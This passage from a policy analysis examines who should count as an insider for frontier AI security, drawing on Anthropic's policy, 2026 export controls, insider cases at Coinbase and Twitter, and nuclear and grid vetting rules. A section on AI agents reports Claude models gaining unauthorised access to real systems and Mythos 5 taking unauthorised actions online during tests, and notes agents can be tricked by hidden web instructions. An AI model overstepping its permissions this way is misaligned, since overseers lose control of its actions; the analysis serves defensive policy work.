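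In February 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that implementing ASL-3 had proved feasible. But Anthropic had dropped the insiders who are hardest to guard against from the standard before it came into use, so the claim gives legislators only limited evidence of what developers can manage.

### What the policy said by July 2026

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and no longer sets out future safeguards as numbered levels with fixed controls. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. Outside its changelog, it neither repeats nor withdraws the exclusion of sophisticated insiders, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic now commits to defending against them.

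Version 3.4 covers insiders in much more detail for a later stage, when AI can replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. It recommends that every frontier developer at that stage be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" could not use that access to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to bind everyone, including the chief executive. This reverses the 2025 footnote, because the people with the most access become the main test of the system.

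However, Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and does not commit to following it alone. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble, including worrying behaviour by "insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". Such monitoring can catch a thief with full access, though possibly only after the weights have been stolen.

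The July version also reduced what ordinary staff can read. Anthropic had promised to share its unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance. It now promises them a lightly redacted version and guarantees the full one to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. Limiting access takes little effort and applies to everyone, but fewer employees could spot a mistake in the full report.

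### Eighteen days of export controls

The government drew the boundary differently. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular item and takes effect without a new regulation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, even one it employed.

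US export law can apply to an employee in San Francisco. Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A release normally happens when someone learns the technology by inspecting it or hearing it explained, even if no file leaves the building. A foreign person here is someone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident and has no protected status such as asylum. Cyber Security News lists deemed exports among the transfers the letter covered.

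The June letter stretched this idea. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented for the government to apply export controls both to AI models and to the provision of access to them. Someone who types questions into a chatbot learns nothing about its weights or source code, so the ordinary meaning of "release" fits poorly. The letter also placed the same restriction on all foreign persons, whether Canadian or Russian, although the need for a licence usually depends on the person's country.

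Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. Its other models stayed available.

The reported reasons for the order had little to do with employees. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Lutnick's letter cited possible use of the models by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic understood the concern to be a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that the company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed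 written support for the government's position. Neither account alleges wrongdoing by staff. The order covered foreign employees because export law distinguishes people by nationality, and it may have kept some of them from working on the weakness that worried the government.

In a second letter, which became public on 26 June, Commerce removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026)). A third letter on 30 June ended the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, after 18 days (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)).

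The second letter is the most useful of the three for setting scope. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place at the organisations on the list, and he restored access for their foreign employees as a group. He relied on how well each organisation controlled access rather than on where each employee was born.

### Nationality or access

At a hypothetical developer with 1,000 technical employees, 300 are foreign persons. Only 60 employees can reach the model weights, and 20 of them are foreign persons. A rule based on access would cover those 60. A rule based on nationality would restrict all 300 foreign persons, including 280 who cannot reach the weights, and would not cover the 40 citizens and permanent residents who can.

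The balance changes if the rule restricts use of the model, as it did in June. Most technical staff at an AI company use its best model every day, often to write code. A foreign engineer who loses access may keep the job but will work more slowly than colleagues who still have it. If a third of a company's engineers could lose access overnight, the company will also find it harder to recruit abroad, even if the government lifts the restriction within weeks.

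| Person | Rule based on nationality | Rule based on role and access |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign engineer with no route to the weights | Restricted | Left alone |
| Foreign engineer who maintains the training servers | Restricted | Vetted and monitored |
| Citizen in the same job who is in debt or angry with the company | Missed | Vetted and monitored |
| Permanent resident with parents in a hostile state | Missed | Vetted if the job gives access |
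| Outsider with a stolen staff password | Missed | Limited to what that account can reach |
| Researcher who remembers an unpublished method | Restricted only if foreign | Missed, unless the rule covers know-how |

The case for limits based on nationality is still serious. Some governments claim a legal right to their citizens' help with intelligence work, and can threaten relatives still living there. An honest employee may give in to that pressure, and a hiring interview will not predict it. Employers also find it harder to check the history of someone who has lived mostly abroad. If stolen weights could help a hostile state build weapons, a government may reasonably choose to lose some good engineers rather than rely on a vetting system that has to be right every time.

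But this argument supports a narrower rule than the June order. The pressure comes from particular states, so the argument gives no reason to exclude Canadians. It applies equally to a naturalised citizen whose parents live in one of those states, yet the export definition does not cover that person. Family ties, foreign income and contact with foreign officials indicate the risk better than citizenship does, and an investigator can ask everyone about them.

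Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue for risk-based vetting, which they believe would let US laboratories keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. A rule like this could require the closest checks for the few people who can read or export the weights, or approve others' requests to do so. People who can change training code would come next, since they could sabotage a model without copying it. People who just use the model would need only an ordinary employment check.

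Two problems would remain. Vetting at hiring goes out of date, so the closest checks have to be repeated. Google, for example, hired Ding three years before he began uploading its files. And a company can check an applicant's criminal record, but it has no access to intelligence files, which may be the only place a link to a foreign intelligence service appears.

The government could help with the second problem. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed a week before the export order, directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships within 120 days with companies that want help securing their most advanced AI. The help may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence on threats, and joint exercises in attacking AI systems. The memorandum does not require companies to accept help, and it does not specify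 which employees officials would check or whether nationality would count against them.

That last detail could be decisive at the highest security levels. RAND's ISL5 calls for clearance like the government's, and US security clearances normally go only to citizens. If officials applied their usual process to a developer's staff, they would in effect impose a nationality rule stricter than export law, because it would also exclude permanent residents. A law meant to require risk-based vetting should therefore set criteria for these checks and give rejected employees a way to challenge mistakes.

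Vetting also does little good if it covers the wrong people. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations. Suppliers had vetted them, but Anthropic admitted in the report that many of those suppliers could not have screened out even the lower tier of attackers it considers.

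These workers could not copy the weights, so the ASL-3 security standard barely applied to them. Yet Anthropic had justified its insider exemption by arguing that the main danger was many people using a model without safeguards. For 11 months, its own contracting arrangements gave many people something close to that, without any theft or jailbreak. A rule based on access will miss this group, however well engineers are vetted, unless it counts access to an unfiltered model as well as access to the weights.

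### AI agents with staff credentials

Some accounts with access to protected assets are now used by AI agents rather than employees. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing and running code, and a developer may give it a login and permissions much like an engineer's. An insider is usually defined as a person, so a rule that copies this definition doesn't cover agents.

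AI agents have much in common with insiders. They have authorised access and can misuse it, and they may go beyond what their users intended. An outsider can also trick them, for example with instructions hidden in a web page, much as a caller can trick an employee. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, after a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. The models were deliberately running without their cyber safeguards in all these tests, so the incidents are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary office work. They are better evidence that an agent should be limited by the network and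 its permissions as well as its instructions.

In other ways an agent is a system. It has no criminal record to check and no relatives an adversary could threaten. Its developer can test it thousands of times before giving it access, record everything it does and withdraw its permissions immediately. But an update can suddenly change its behaviour, and every copy has the same flaws.

This last difference matters for two-party control. If one agent requests access to the weights and a second copy of the same model approves it, the second approval is not an independent check. Anthropic said in its 2025 activation report that it was already using Claude to help review routine code changes, mainly to less sensitive files, under the rules that protect its weights and security software. This saves reviewers' time, but a security rule should not let an AI's approval replace the second person's.

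The rule should set the duties for AI agents one at a time, because classing agents as either insiders or systems would get some duties wrong. A developer can't run a background check on an agent, and treating it as ordinary software might let it hold broad permissions indefinitely, as many automated programs do. The access rules should cover agents as they cover staff: least privilege, temporary permissions, logs, and human approval for anything that could move or alter the weights. Instead of vetting an agent, the developer should test each new version before giving it any credentials and name an employee who is responsible for what it does.

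An agent should also have no more access than the person it is working for. Otherwise an engineer who is not allowed to open a file can ask an agent to open it and summarise the contents.

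## Non-technical staff: support agents, help desks, facilities and executives

Most of Anthropic's non-technical staff were probably "basic" insiders under its 2025 policy, because they had no access to systems that process model weights. That label doesn't account for access they could help someone else get. A help-desk agent may be able to reset an engineer's password, and an executive can tell the engineer to skip a check. The phrase "connected to" in the 2023 proposal does not make clear which of these powers count.

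### Five routes to a protected asset

A person without a technical job can expose an asset in five ways, and each needs its own control.

| Route | Example at a frontier developer | Control that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Standing access to systems or documents | A support agent can open users' conversations | Allow each record to be opened only for a current task, and compare the logs with the tasks |
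| Physical presence | A cleaner works alone in a server hall | Escorts, separate badge zones and a ban on personal devices |
| Power to reset credentials or approve access | A help-desk agent gives a caller a new password | Confirm the caller's identity through a separate channel, with a second agent for sensitive accounts |
| Knowledge of sites, suppliers and plans | An accountant knows where the next data centre will be and who will build it | Give each person only the part they need, and track copies of the full plan |
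| Authority over others | An executive demands an urgent exception | Procedures that bind executives, and a right for staff to refuse |

Different routes of attack need different controls. A background check does little to stop a caller from deceiving an honest help-desk agent, and calling back to verify a caller's identity does nothing about an agent who has taken a bribe. A rule that only required "vetting and training" for all non-technical staff would leave several of these routes open.

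Some people have only one route. The intern who scanned Linwei Ding's badge at Google needed nothing except permission to be in the building.

### Bribed support agents at Coinbase

A 2025 breach at Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, shows how support staff can misuse ordinary access. On 11 May the company received an email from someone who claimed to have information about customer accounts and internal documents, and wanted money to keep it private. Coinbase's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Thrunt reproduces, says the sender had apparently paid several contractors or employees in support roles outside the United States to collect the information from systems they needed for their jobs.

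According to Infosecurity Magazine, a second filing, with Maine's attorney general, listed 69,461 affected customers and dated the breach to 26 December 2024, four and a half months before the email. The stolen data included names, home addresses, images of identity documents and parts of bank account numbers, but not passwords or the private keys that control customers' cryptocurrency. Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase Sued Over Bribed Workers’ Disclosure of User Data* (2025) reported that Coinbase expected to spend between $180 million and $400 million on repairs and reimbursement. That is about $2,600 to $5,800 per affected customer. Weiss and Roberts (2025) described the breach as the biggest security incident in the company's history.

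In its notice to customers, Coinbase said the attackers, who demanded a $20 million ransom, wanted the data so they could appear credible when they contacted customers and tried to persuade them to move their funds. Personal details stolen from a frontier developer could similarly help a caller impersonate an engineer to the help desk.

Paganini (2025) reported in *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* that Coinbase had detected improper access by support staff in the months before the extortion email and had dismissed those involved. The company seems to have caught individuals without recognising that they were part of a campaign. A security rule could require developers to check, whenever they dismiss someone for misusing access, whether colleagues have opened similar records.

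Limits on how many records an agent could open might not have helped. If ten agents had shared the copying evenly over those four and a half months, each would have opened about 50 extra records a day, which might not stand out at a busy support desk. Checking that each opened record matched a customer's open request would have been a better test, though an agent could still have copied the details of customers who had asked for help.

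In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent in India (Bloomberg Government, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025). The company's next annual report (Coinbase, 2026) describes special training for certain teams depending on their role or the information they can access. This is a sensible way to choose whom to train, but the bribed agents presumably knew they were breaking the rules.

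### A partnerships manager at Twitter

Ahmad Abouammo worked at Twitter, now X, helping well-known people in the Middle East and North Africa use the site. The federal appeals court opinion *United States v. Abouammo* (9th Cir. 2024) describes how he met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to the Saudi prince Mohammed bin Salman. In London in December 2014, Binasaker gave him a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed an anonymous account that accused the Saudi royal family of corruption.

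Over the next few months, Abouammo repeatedly looked up that account in an internal tool called Profile Viewer, which could show him a user's email address, phone number and IP address. Binasaker wired $100,000 in February 2015 and the same amount twice more after Abouammo left Twitter that May. Investigators never recovered the two men's encrypted messages. The trial judge acknowledged there was no direct evidence that Abouammo had passed the details on, but found significant circumstantial evidence.

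A jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, and acquitted him on five others. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in December 2024 but vacated his 42-month prison sentence. On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed on one count in *Abouammo v. United States*. He had created a false invoice at his home in Seattle while FBI agents waited downstairs, so prosecutors should not have tried him for it in San Francisco. The Star-Telegram reported that the ruling did not affect the other counts, so it does not weaken the evidence that he misused his access.

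Twitter could have given him less access and still let him do his job. He was expected to handle complaints about impostors, so he had a plausible reason to look up some accounts. But a separate team verified users' identities, and the tool could have shown him an account's status while hiding its owner's phone number. It could also have required a complaint number before opening a profile.

Such limits would not have been enough. Abouammo told the FBI that he had introduced a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, to his Saudi contacts. Alzabarah then repeatedly opened the same account, and fled to Saudi Arabia after Twitter questioned him. People whose job is to meet influential outsiders can introduce those outsiders to colleagues with better access, even if they have none themselves. A developer therefore needs to require staff to report gifts and unusual requests, including partnerships and sales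 staff who cannot open a protected asset.

### A help desk and a British retailer

An honest employee can also let an attacker in. In April 2025 attackers broke into the systems of Marks & Spencer, a British retailer. In July its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had impersonated someone using that person's details, and had got in partly through an outside company. By then the National Cyber Security Centre, a UK government body, had advised organisations to review how their help desks check a caller's identity before resetting a password. The testimony and the advice suggest that the attackers deceived a help desk, though Norman's evidence left some of the method unclear. Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and expected the attack to reduce its operating profit by around £300 million.

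A help desk that verifies callers by date of birth or employee number is relying on facts that a thief can buy. Ending the call and ringing the number on file is safer, as is asking the employee's manager to confirm the request. The Frontier Model Forum recommends login methods that resist phishing, but such a login is only as secure as the procedure for replacing it. A developer could require employees who can reach the model weights to collect replacement security keys in person, although engineers who travel or work remotely would sometimes lose a day's work as a result.

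### The evidence from AI companies

The best-known allegation about a non-technical employee at an AI company comes from Elon Musk's xAI. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, accusing it of inducing former xAI staff, including an unnamed senior finance executive, to steal trade secrets. Keegan reports in *Musk’s xAI sues OpenAI, alleging theft of trade secrets* that xAI claims the executive knew how it builds data centres so quickly and took that knowledge to OpenAI. xAI had completed its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days and called this speed its "secret sauce". According to the law firm Beck Reed Riden, xAI alleged in a later version of the complaint that he took a confidential expansion plan to OpenAI and accepted a job there managing chip purchases and construction.

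OpenAI (2025) denies the allegation. It replied in court that the executive had worked at xAI for three months, left over conduct there that he considered unlawful, and had no contact with OpenAI until several weeks later. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) argued that the original complaint did not accuse him of downloading or using anything, and that his phrase "secret sauce" referred to the people on xAI's data-centre team, not to any plan.

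Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 but let xAI amend its complaint. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) quotes her finding that "mere possession of trade secrets" is not misappropriation. xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI encouraged theft or that the former employees used stolen secrets at OpenAI. She dismissed the case again on 15 June, without permission to amend, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the second ruling focused on an engineer. OpenAI was the only defendant, so neither ruling settled whether the finance executive had taken anything.

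The allegation still helps decide scope, because it describes knowledge that finance staff do need. Someone who approves the budget for a data centre will often know where it will be, who will supply the chips and when it will open. A rival could use this to compete for the same chips, and a saboteur could use it to choose which supplier to attack.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the other case, a breach in which an unauthorised group reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a contractor's access. The breach is a reason for a rule to cover suppliers' staff, but it may not have involved non-technical work, since developers also give contractors access so they can test models or write code.

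This evidence is very thin. One item is a disputed allegation in a lawsuit that failed, and the other is a reported breach through a contractor. Neither shows that a non-technical employee of a frontier developer gave away a protected asset. The case for covering these staff therefore rests mainly on evidence from other industries, and on the fact that AI companies also have help desks, shared mailboxes and cleaners.

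The shortage of known cases is only weak evidence that the danger is small. Much of what the public knows about the Coinbase theft comes from reports the company had to file because its shares trade publicly and the thieves took personal data. A privately owned developer that lost research plans through a bribed employee might not have to report it, even under the three state laws on frontier AI.

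### How electricity and nuclear rules choose people

US electricity and nuclear regulators also have to decide which workers could help an attacker, and they start with access. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes the electricity standard, CIP-004, for companies that run the power grid. Its main duties apply to employees and contractors with authorised electronic access, or authorised *unescorted* physical access, to the more important computer systems that control the grid.

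For these people, a company has to act at three stages:

- *Before access*, it confirms the person's identity, checks seven years of criminal history and provides training suited to the role.
- *During access*, it reinforces good security practice every quarter, repeats the training at least every 15 months and renews the criminal record check at least every seven years. It also checks every quarter that each person with access has authorisation.
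- *When someone leaves*, it removes their remote access and their ability to enter unescorted within 24 hours.

A cleaner with access to a grid control centre's server room needs the same criminal record check as an engineer who logs in to the servers, unless the cleaner is always escorted. The standard does not require this check for people who can only see sensitive information about the systems, but the company must authorise their access according to need and review it regularly.

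The rule on removing access promptly also depends on knowing every way a person receives company information. OpenAI claimed that xAI had employees use personal messaging apps on their own devices for work, and sometimes kept sending company information to those devices after people had left. If that is true, closing an employee's company login would not have ended their access.

The rule for nuclear power plants, section 73.56 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, goes further. It covers:

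- people with unescorted access to a plant's protected areas, or to the vital areas inside them that contain its most important equipment
- people whose duties let them take electronic actions, on site or remotely, that could harm safety, security or emergency preparedness
- people responsible for carrying out the plant's defence, such as armed guards and alarm operators
- the officials who decide whether others may have access

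The last item is especially relevant to a frontier developer because it covers people based on their power to approve access. A reviewing official may never touch a reactor control but could approve access for someone who wants to.

The nuclear checks are also much more intrusive. They include employment and credit history, enquiries about character, a criminal record check and a psychological assessment. Supervisors and colleagues must then watch for and report worrying behaviour, and workers must report their own arrests.

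Neither rule can be copied unchanged. A nuclear plant has fences and gates that show where the protected area begins, while a frontier developer's documents may be in mailboxes, shared folders and a supplier's systems. Neither rule covers a finance director merely for knowing where the company plans to build, or an executive merely for being able to pressure an engineer. Both also depend on first deciding which systems or areas matter, because a developer that has not listed its protected assets and their locations cannot say who has access to them.

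### A testable replacement for "connected to"

A security rule could cover any employee, contractor or supplier's worker who meets at least one of these conditions:

1. *Access.* The person can open, copy, change or delete a protected asset or restricted document, can use a model without its usual safeguards, or is eligible to request permission for any of these.
2. *Presence.* The person can enter, without an escort, a room that contains a protected asset or the power and cooling equipment it depends on.
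3. *Approval.* The person can create, restore or approve access that meets either of the conditions above, including by resetting someone else's login.
4. *Authority.* The person can waive a security control or order someone else to waive it.

The first condition covers knowledge by covering the documents that contain it. Restricted documents would include security arrangements, unpublished plans for sites and suppliers, and design documents whose theft could endanger people outside the company. Staff would still have to keep the contents confidential after losing access to the documents. The clause on unfiltered models would cover contract workers who rate those models' answers.

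Each condition refers to something a developer can record: account permissions, badge permissions, who can reset logins, and a written list of people who may grant exceptions. The Frontier Model Forum already recommends keeping accurate records of credentials and permissions and labeling sensitive information. An inspector could use the records to draw up a list of covered people and compare it with the developer's own. The inspector could then choose some people not on the list and test whether their accounts or badges give them access to anything they shouldn't have.

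The approval condition could spread through the whole company. If a help-desk agent can reset an engineer's login, then anyone who can reset the agent's login can also get into the engineer's account. A developer can prevent this by having a small, separate desk handle the accounts of covered people, and by letting that desk's members reset one another's logins only with a second person's agreement. If a company had 30 help-desk agents and gave this work to six of them, the other 24 would no longer meet the condition.

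An advantage of defining scope by access is that a company can take people out of scope by removing powers they don't need, which also makes the company safer. If scope followed job titles, the company could take people out of scope by changing their titles, without improving security.

### Five jobs under the definition

| Person | Usual result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Not covered | Permission to create staff accounts or open restricted lists of who works on secret projects |
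| Cleaner | Covered only if unescorted in a protected room | An escort, or a different cleaning area |
| Help-desk agent | Covered if able to reset a covered person's login | A separate desk for those accounts |
| Finance director | Covered | Budgets without sites or suppliers, and no power to overrule the security team |
| Executive assistant | Covered if able to open a covered executive's mailbox | Access to the calendar only, with sensitive entries hidden |

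Recruiters handle applications and job offers, which do not give them direct access to protected assets. The xAI lawsuit includes an example of how to keep recruiting separate from those assets. xAI suggested that a link an OpenAI recruiter sent to a candidate was suspicious because it led to cloud storage. OpenAI replied that the folder contained documents about pay and benefits, and that the candidate could not upload anything to it. Recruiters who work in a separate system like this do not need the strictest checks, but they do need basic training because they open files from strangers as part of the job. An applicant could also be a spy, so someone other than the recruiter should decide what a new employee may access.

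The rule covers a cleaner who works alone in a server hall, even if a contractor employs them. It doesn't cover a cleaner in an ordinary office, provided that staff don't leave restricted documents on their desks. For the server hall, the developer can either check the cleaner's identity and criminal record and ban personal devices, or send an escort. The escort has to watch the work and know what would be suspicious, so a colleague busy on a laptop offers little protection.

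The reset procedure should provide most of the protection at the help desk. Agents need clear instructions to refuse any caller who fails the identity check, however senior or angry the caller is. A criminal record check is reasonable for anyone who can reset the login of an engineer with access to the weights. It is less useful than requiring a second agent for the reset, because most people who accept a bribe for the first time have no criminal record.

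The rule covers the finance director because of both the documents they see and the authority they hold. The director might insist on a cheaper supplier that the security team has objected to, or demand that staff email a full construction plan. The developer can share costs without exact locations wherever that is enough, and require the head of security to approve exceptions in writing. The developer should not stop the director from working for a competitor later.

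An executive assistant who reads a chief executive's email may see more restricted documents than most engineers do. The assistant also sends instructions on the executive's behalf, so colleagues are used to acting on them quickly. Anyone who shares an executive's mailbox should meet the same security requirements as the executive, and staff should confirm unusual requests by calling the executive or the assistant.

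Not everyone on the list needs the same checks. Intrusive vetting is easier to justify for someone who can approve access to the weights than for someone who can read one construction plan. The number of people covered also affects the budget, and the next section estimates the cost per person.

### Privacy, fairness and morale

A developer can monitor its assets, recording details such as who opened a file and which login an agent reset, or it can monitor its staff through credit reports, social media and colleagues' observations. Monitoring assets is much easier on staff, and it would have captured the important lookups at Twitter and Coinbase without anyone knowing about a worker's debts. It would not have revealed the watch Abouammo received in London, so there is some case for asking covered staff about gifts and outside payments. The case for giving help-desk agents the psychological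 assessment that nuclear workers have to take is weak.

Vetting can also be unfair to the people with the least power, such as support agents and cleaners, who often earn little and work for outside companies. Rejecting applicants who are in debt would exclude many honest people for being poor, and it might not have stopped the agents at Coinbase from taking bribes. An old conviction for something unrelated to theft or fraud should not automatically exclude a cleaner. CIP-004 requires a criminal record check but lets companies set their own criteria for judging the results, so some fairness is possible but not guaranteed.

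The nuclear rule protects workers better in this respect. A plant needs the worker's signed consent before starting a background investigation. If it refuses access, it must give its reasons and let the worker provide more information, and the worker can ask for an independent review. A frontier security rule should copy these safeguards for suppliers' staff as well as employees. Otherwise a cleaning company could quietly drop a worker the developer had rejected by mistake.

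Staff with valuable knowledge also need protection from suspicion. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, explains that California courts reject the theory of "inevitable disclosure", under which an employer can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. The courts have reasoned that accepting this theory would turn ordinary employment agreements into bans on working for competitors. A security rule should not bring the theory back by treating a finance director who resigns as a probable thief. A confidentiality duty also should not stop employees from telling the authorities about conduct they believe is illegal. This protection matters even more if OpenAI's account of the xAI executive is accurate.

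Tishler also points out that employers can rarely tell from outside whether a competitor's AI system contains a stolen method. This gives them a stronger reason to limit access beforehand, and favours giving fewer people the full expansion plan over pursuing everyone who has read it.

Morale will suffer if the rules seem to assume that junior staff are dishonest and executives are not. Anthropic recommends controls that bind even the chief executive at a later stage of AI development, but there is no reason to wait before applying ordinary security procedures to executives. A help-desk agent who sees the chief executive go through the same identity check as everyone else will find it easier to refuse an impostor.

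Colleagues are often the first to notice that someone is in trouble, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends training that makes employees more accountable to one another. But people may hide debts, illness or a threat to their family if they expect a report to end their career. A developer will hear about more of these problems if it offers help first and removes access only when there is a specific risk. It should also treat staff who are deceived differently from staff who take bribes. A support agent who expects to be fired for being fooled by a caller has a reason to stay silent, and the security team may then learn of the call too late for locking the account to help.

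## What a wider boundary costs: nuclear plants and a worked example

Costafreda-Fu and colleagues kept their 2023 list short to limit cost and inconvenience, but they didn't estimate either. US nuclear power plant operators have worked with a much wider boundary since 2009, when a federal cybersecurity rule (10 CFR 73.54) began requiring them to protect digital systems "associated with" safety, security and emergency preparedness. That phrase is about as loose as "connected to" in the 2023 proposal.

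Each plant analyses its equipment and lists what needs protection, known as its critical digital assets. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, says in its guidance that companies had expected "small handfuls" of assets to need a cybersecurity assessment. Plants instead listed many hundreds, if not thousands, even where they had no digital safety systems.

### The petition to narrow the rule

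In June 2014 the institute filed a petition, PRM-73-18, asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to narrow its rule. Pietrangelo (2014) complained on the industry's behalf in *Petition to Amend 10 CFR 73.54* that plants were having to protect fax machines, pagers and the calculators that emergency staff use. Some had listed most of the digital equipment on site. An industry comparison found that fewer than 10% of the listed assets were related to safety functions and fewer than 1% had a link to radiological sabotage, meaning a deliberate act that endangers the public through radiation. The industry compiled these figures itself, and the second depends on how direct the link has to be, which was the point in dispute.

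The petition asked the NRC to replace the broad list of functions with two tests.

| Digital systems associated with | Rule as it stood in 2014 | Industry's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment needed to prevent reactor core damage or sabotage of spent fuel | Covered | Covered |
| Equipment whose failure would trigger an emergency shutdown | Covered | Covered |
| Other safety functions | Covered | Left out |
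| Security functions | Covered | Only if they meet one of the first two tests |
| Emergency preparedness, including communication with people off site | Covered | Only if they meet one of the first two tests |

Pietrangelo argued that the wide scope took attention and money away from the equipment that mattered most. Two operators had told the NRC that their costs were well above the official estimate, mainly because the rule covered many assets unrelated to safety, but the petition gives no dollar figures. Each added asset could also mean vetting more staff, because people with access to the listed systems, extensive knowledge of them or administrative control over them must repeat parts of the nuclear background check. A frontier AI rule that vets people by access would have the same problem if its asset list were too long.

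The NRC's enforcement of the rule probably encouraged plants to make long lists of assets. By March 2014 the NRC had found 33 violations connected with identifying assets in 24 inspections. Plants risked a violation if they left out an asset, but adding an unnecessary one only cost them money.

### The regulator's answer

The NRC denied the petition in August 2021, seven years after receiving it, although 15 of the 19 public comments had supported it. The NRC's *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* (2021) gave two main reasons for keeping the wide scope. An asset that can't damage the reactor directly may still give an attacker a route to one that can. Emergency systems are also essential for limiting the harm from sabotage, since a plant with broken communications may be unable to alert responders.

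The first reason closely resembles the dependency argument for model weights, that a rule about one asset has to cover the paths to it. The second reason applies to equipment that may not be on any such path. For an AI developer, this might include the logs and contact lists it needs after a theft, which an attacker could destroy to delay the response.

The NRC also denied that its rule required plants to protect equipment that didn't matter. The rule covers only assets whose compromise could harm the listed functions, and the NRC said that many plants had listed too much out of caution. But it acknowledged that in 2009 it had underestimated the rule's cost, because there were far more critical assets than it had expected. A legislator could avoid some of these problems by asking a few frontier developers to draw up trial lists of assets and staff before a rule takes effect.

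Neither side measured how much attention the extra assets diverted. Some commenters said that spending on the rule competed with plant improvements that would make accidents less likely, which is plausible for any company with a fixed budget. But the order of the work weakens this argument. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Cyber Security Inspections at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) explains that plants had to apply controls to the most important assets in an early phase, before the full programme. They finished that phase by the end of 2012, so the wide list did not prevent them from starting with the equipment that mattered most.

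### Sorting assets by consequence

The NRC kept the rule's text and worked with the industry on guidance for sorting the assets. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 13-10* (2014) has plants assess the consequences of a compromise before deciding how to apply controls. Some assets then need only a minimum set of controls, and a plant may protect others by alternative means.

Later guidance also affects which assets go on the list. In May 2022 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2022) accepted guidance that lets a plant consider other ways to perform an emergency function when deciding whether an asset is critical. For example, if staff can reach the local authorities by several independent routes, losing one fax machine may not matter. An AI developer could apply the same test to a cooling controller at a site with a spare system. The test would not work for model weights, because having a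 second copy doesn't make the theft of the first less harmful.

Disagreements continued after the assets were sorted. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) counted 339 deficiencies across 73 controls between January 2022 and September 2025, more than in any other area of nuclear security. Some operators blamed unclear guidance and inspectors who interpreted it differently. During an inspection the auditors watched, plant staff and inspectors disagreed about how to evaluate particular controls. The auditors still judged the inspection programme fundamentally robust, and the number of findings had fallen since 2022.

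A wide boundary also takes a lot of work to inspect. Under the standard guidance, each plant has 147 controls to implement. The country has 55 operating plants and 24 qualified inspectors, eight of whom have less than a year's experience. The 2019 audit found that inspections of the full programme, which took a four-person team two separate weeks on site, were effective but could not continue indefinitely. From 2026 the NRC is inspecting each plant every three years instead of every two, which reduces inspections from 27 to 19 a year. A frontier AI regulator with a long asset list and few inspectors would face the same choice: inspect everything rarely, or inspect only the important assets so that it can do so often.

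The argument about burden now extends to nuclear security in general. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed replacing prescriptive security requirements with performance-based ones, which it said would reduce unnecessary burden while keeping protection strong (*NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*). The Union of Concerned Scientists replied in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the aim was "simply to save reactor owners money" and that the changes would leave plants more vulnerable.

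### How much security is worth buying

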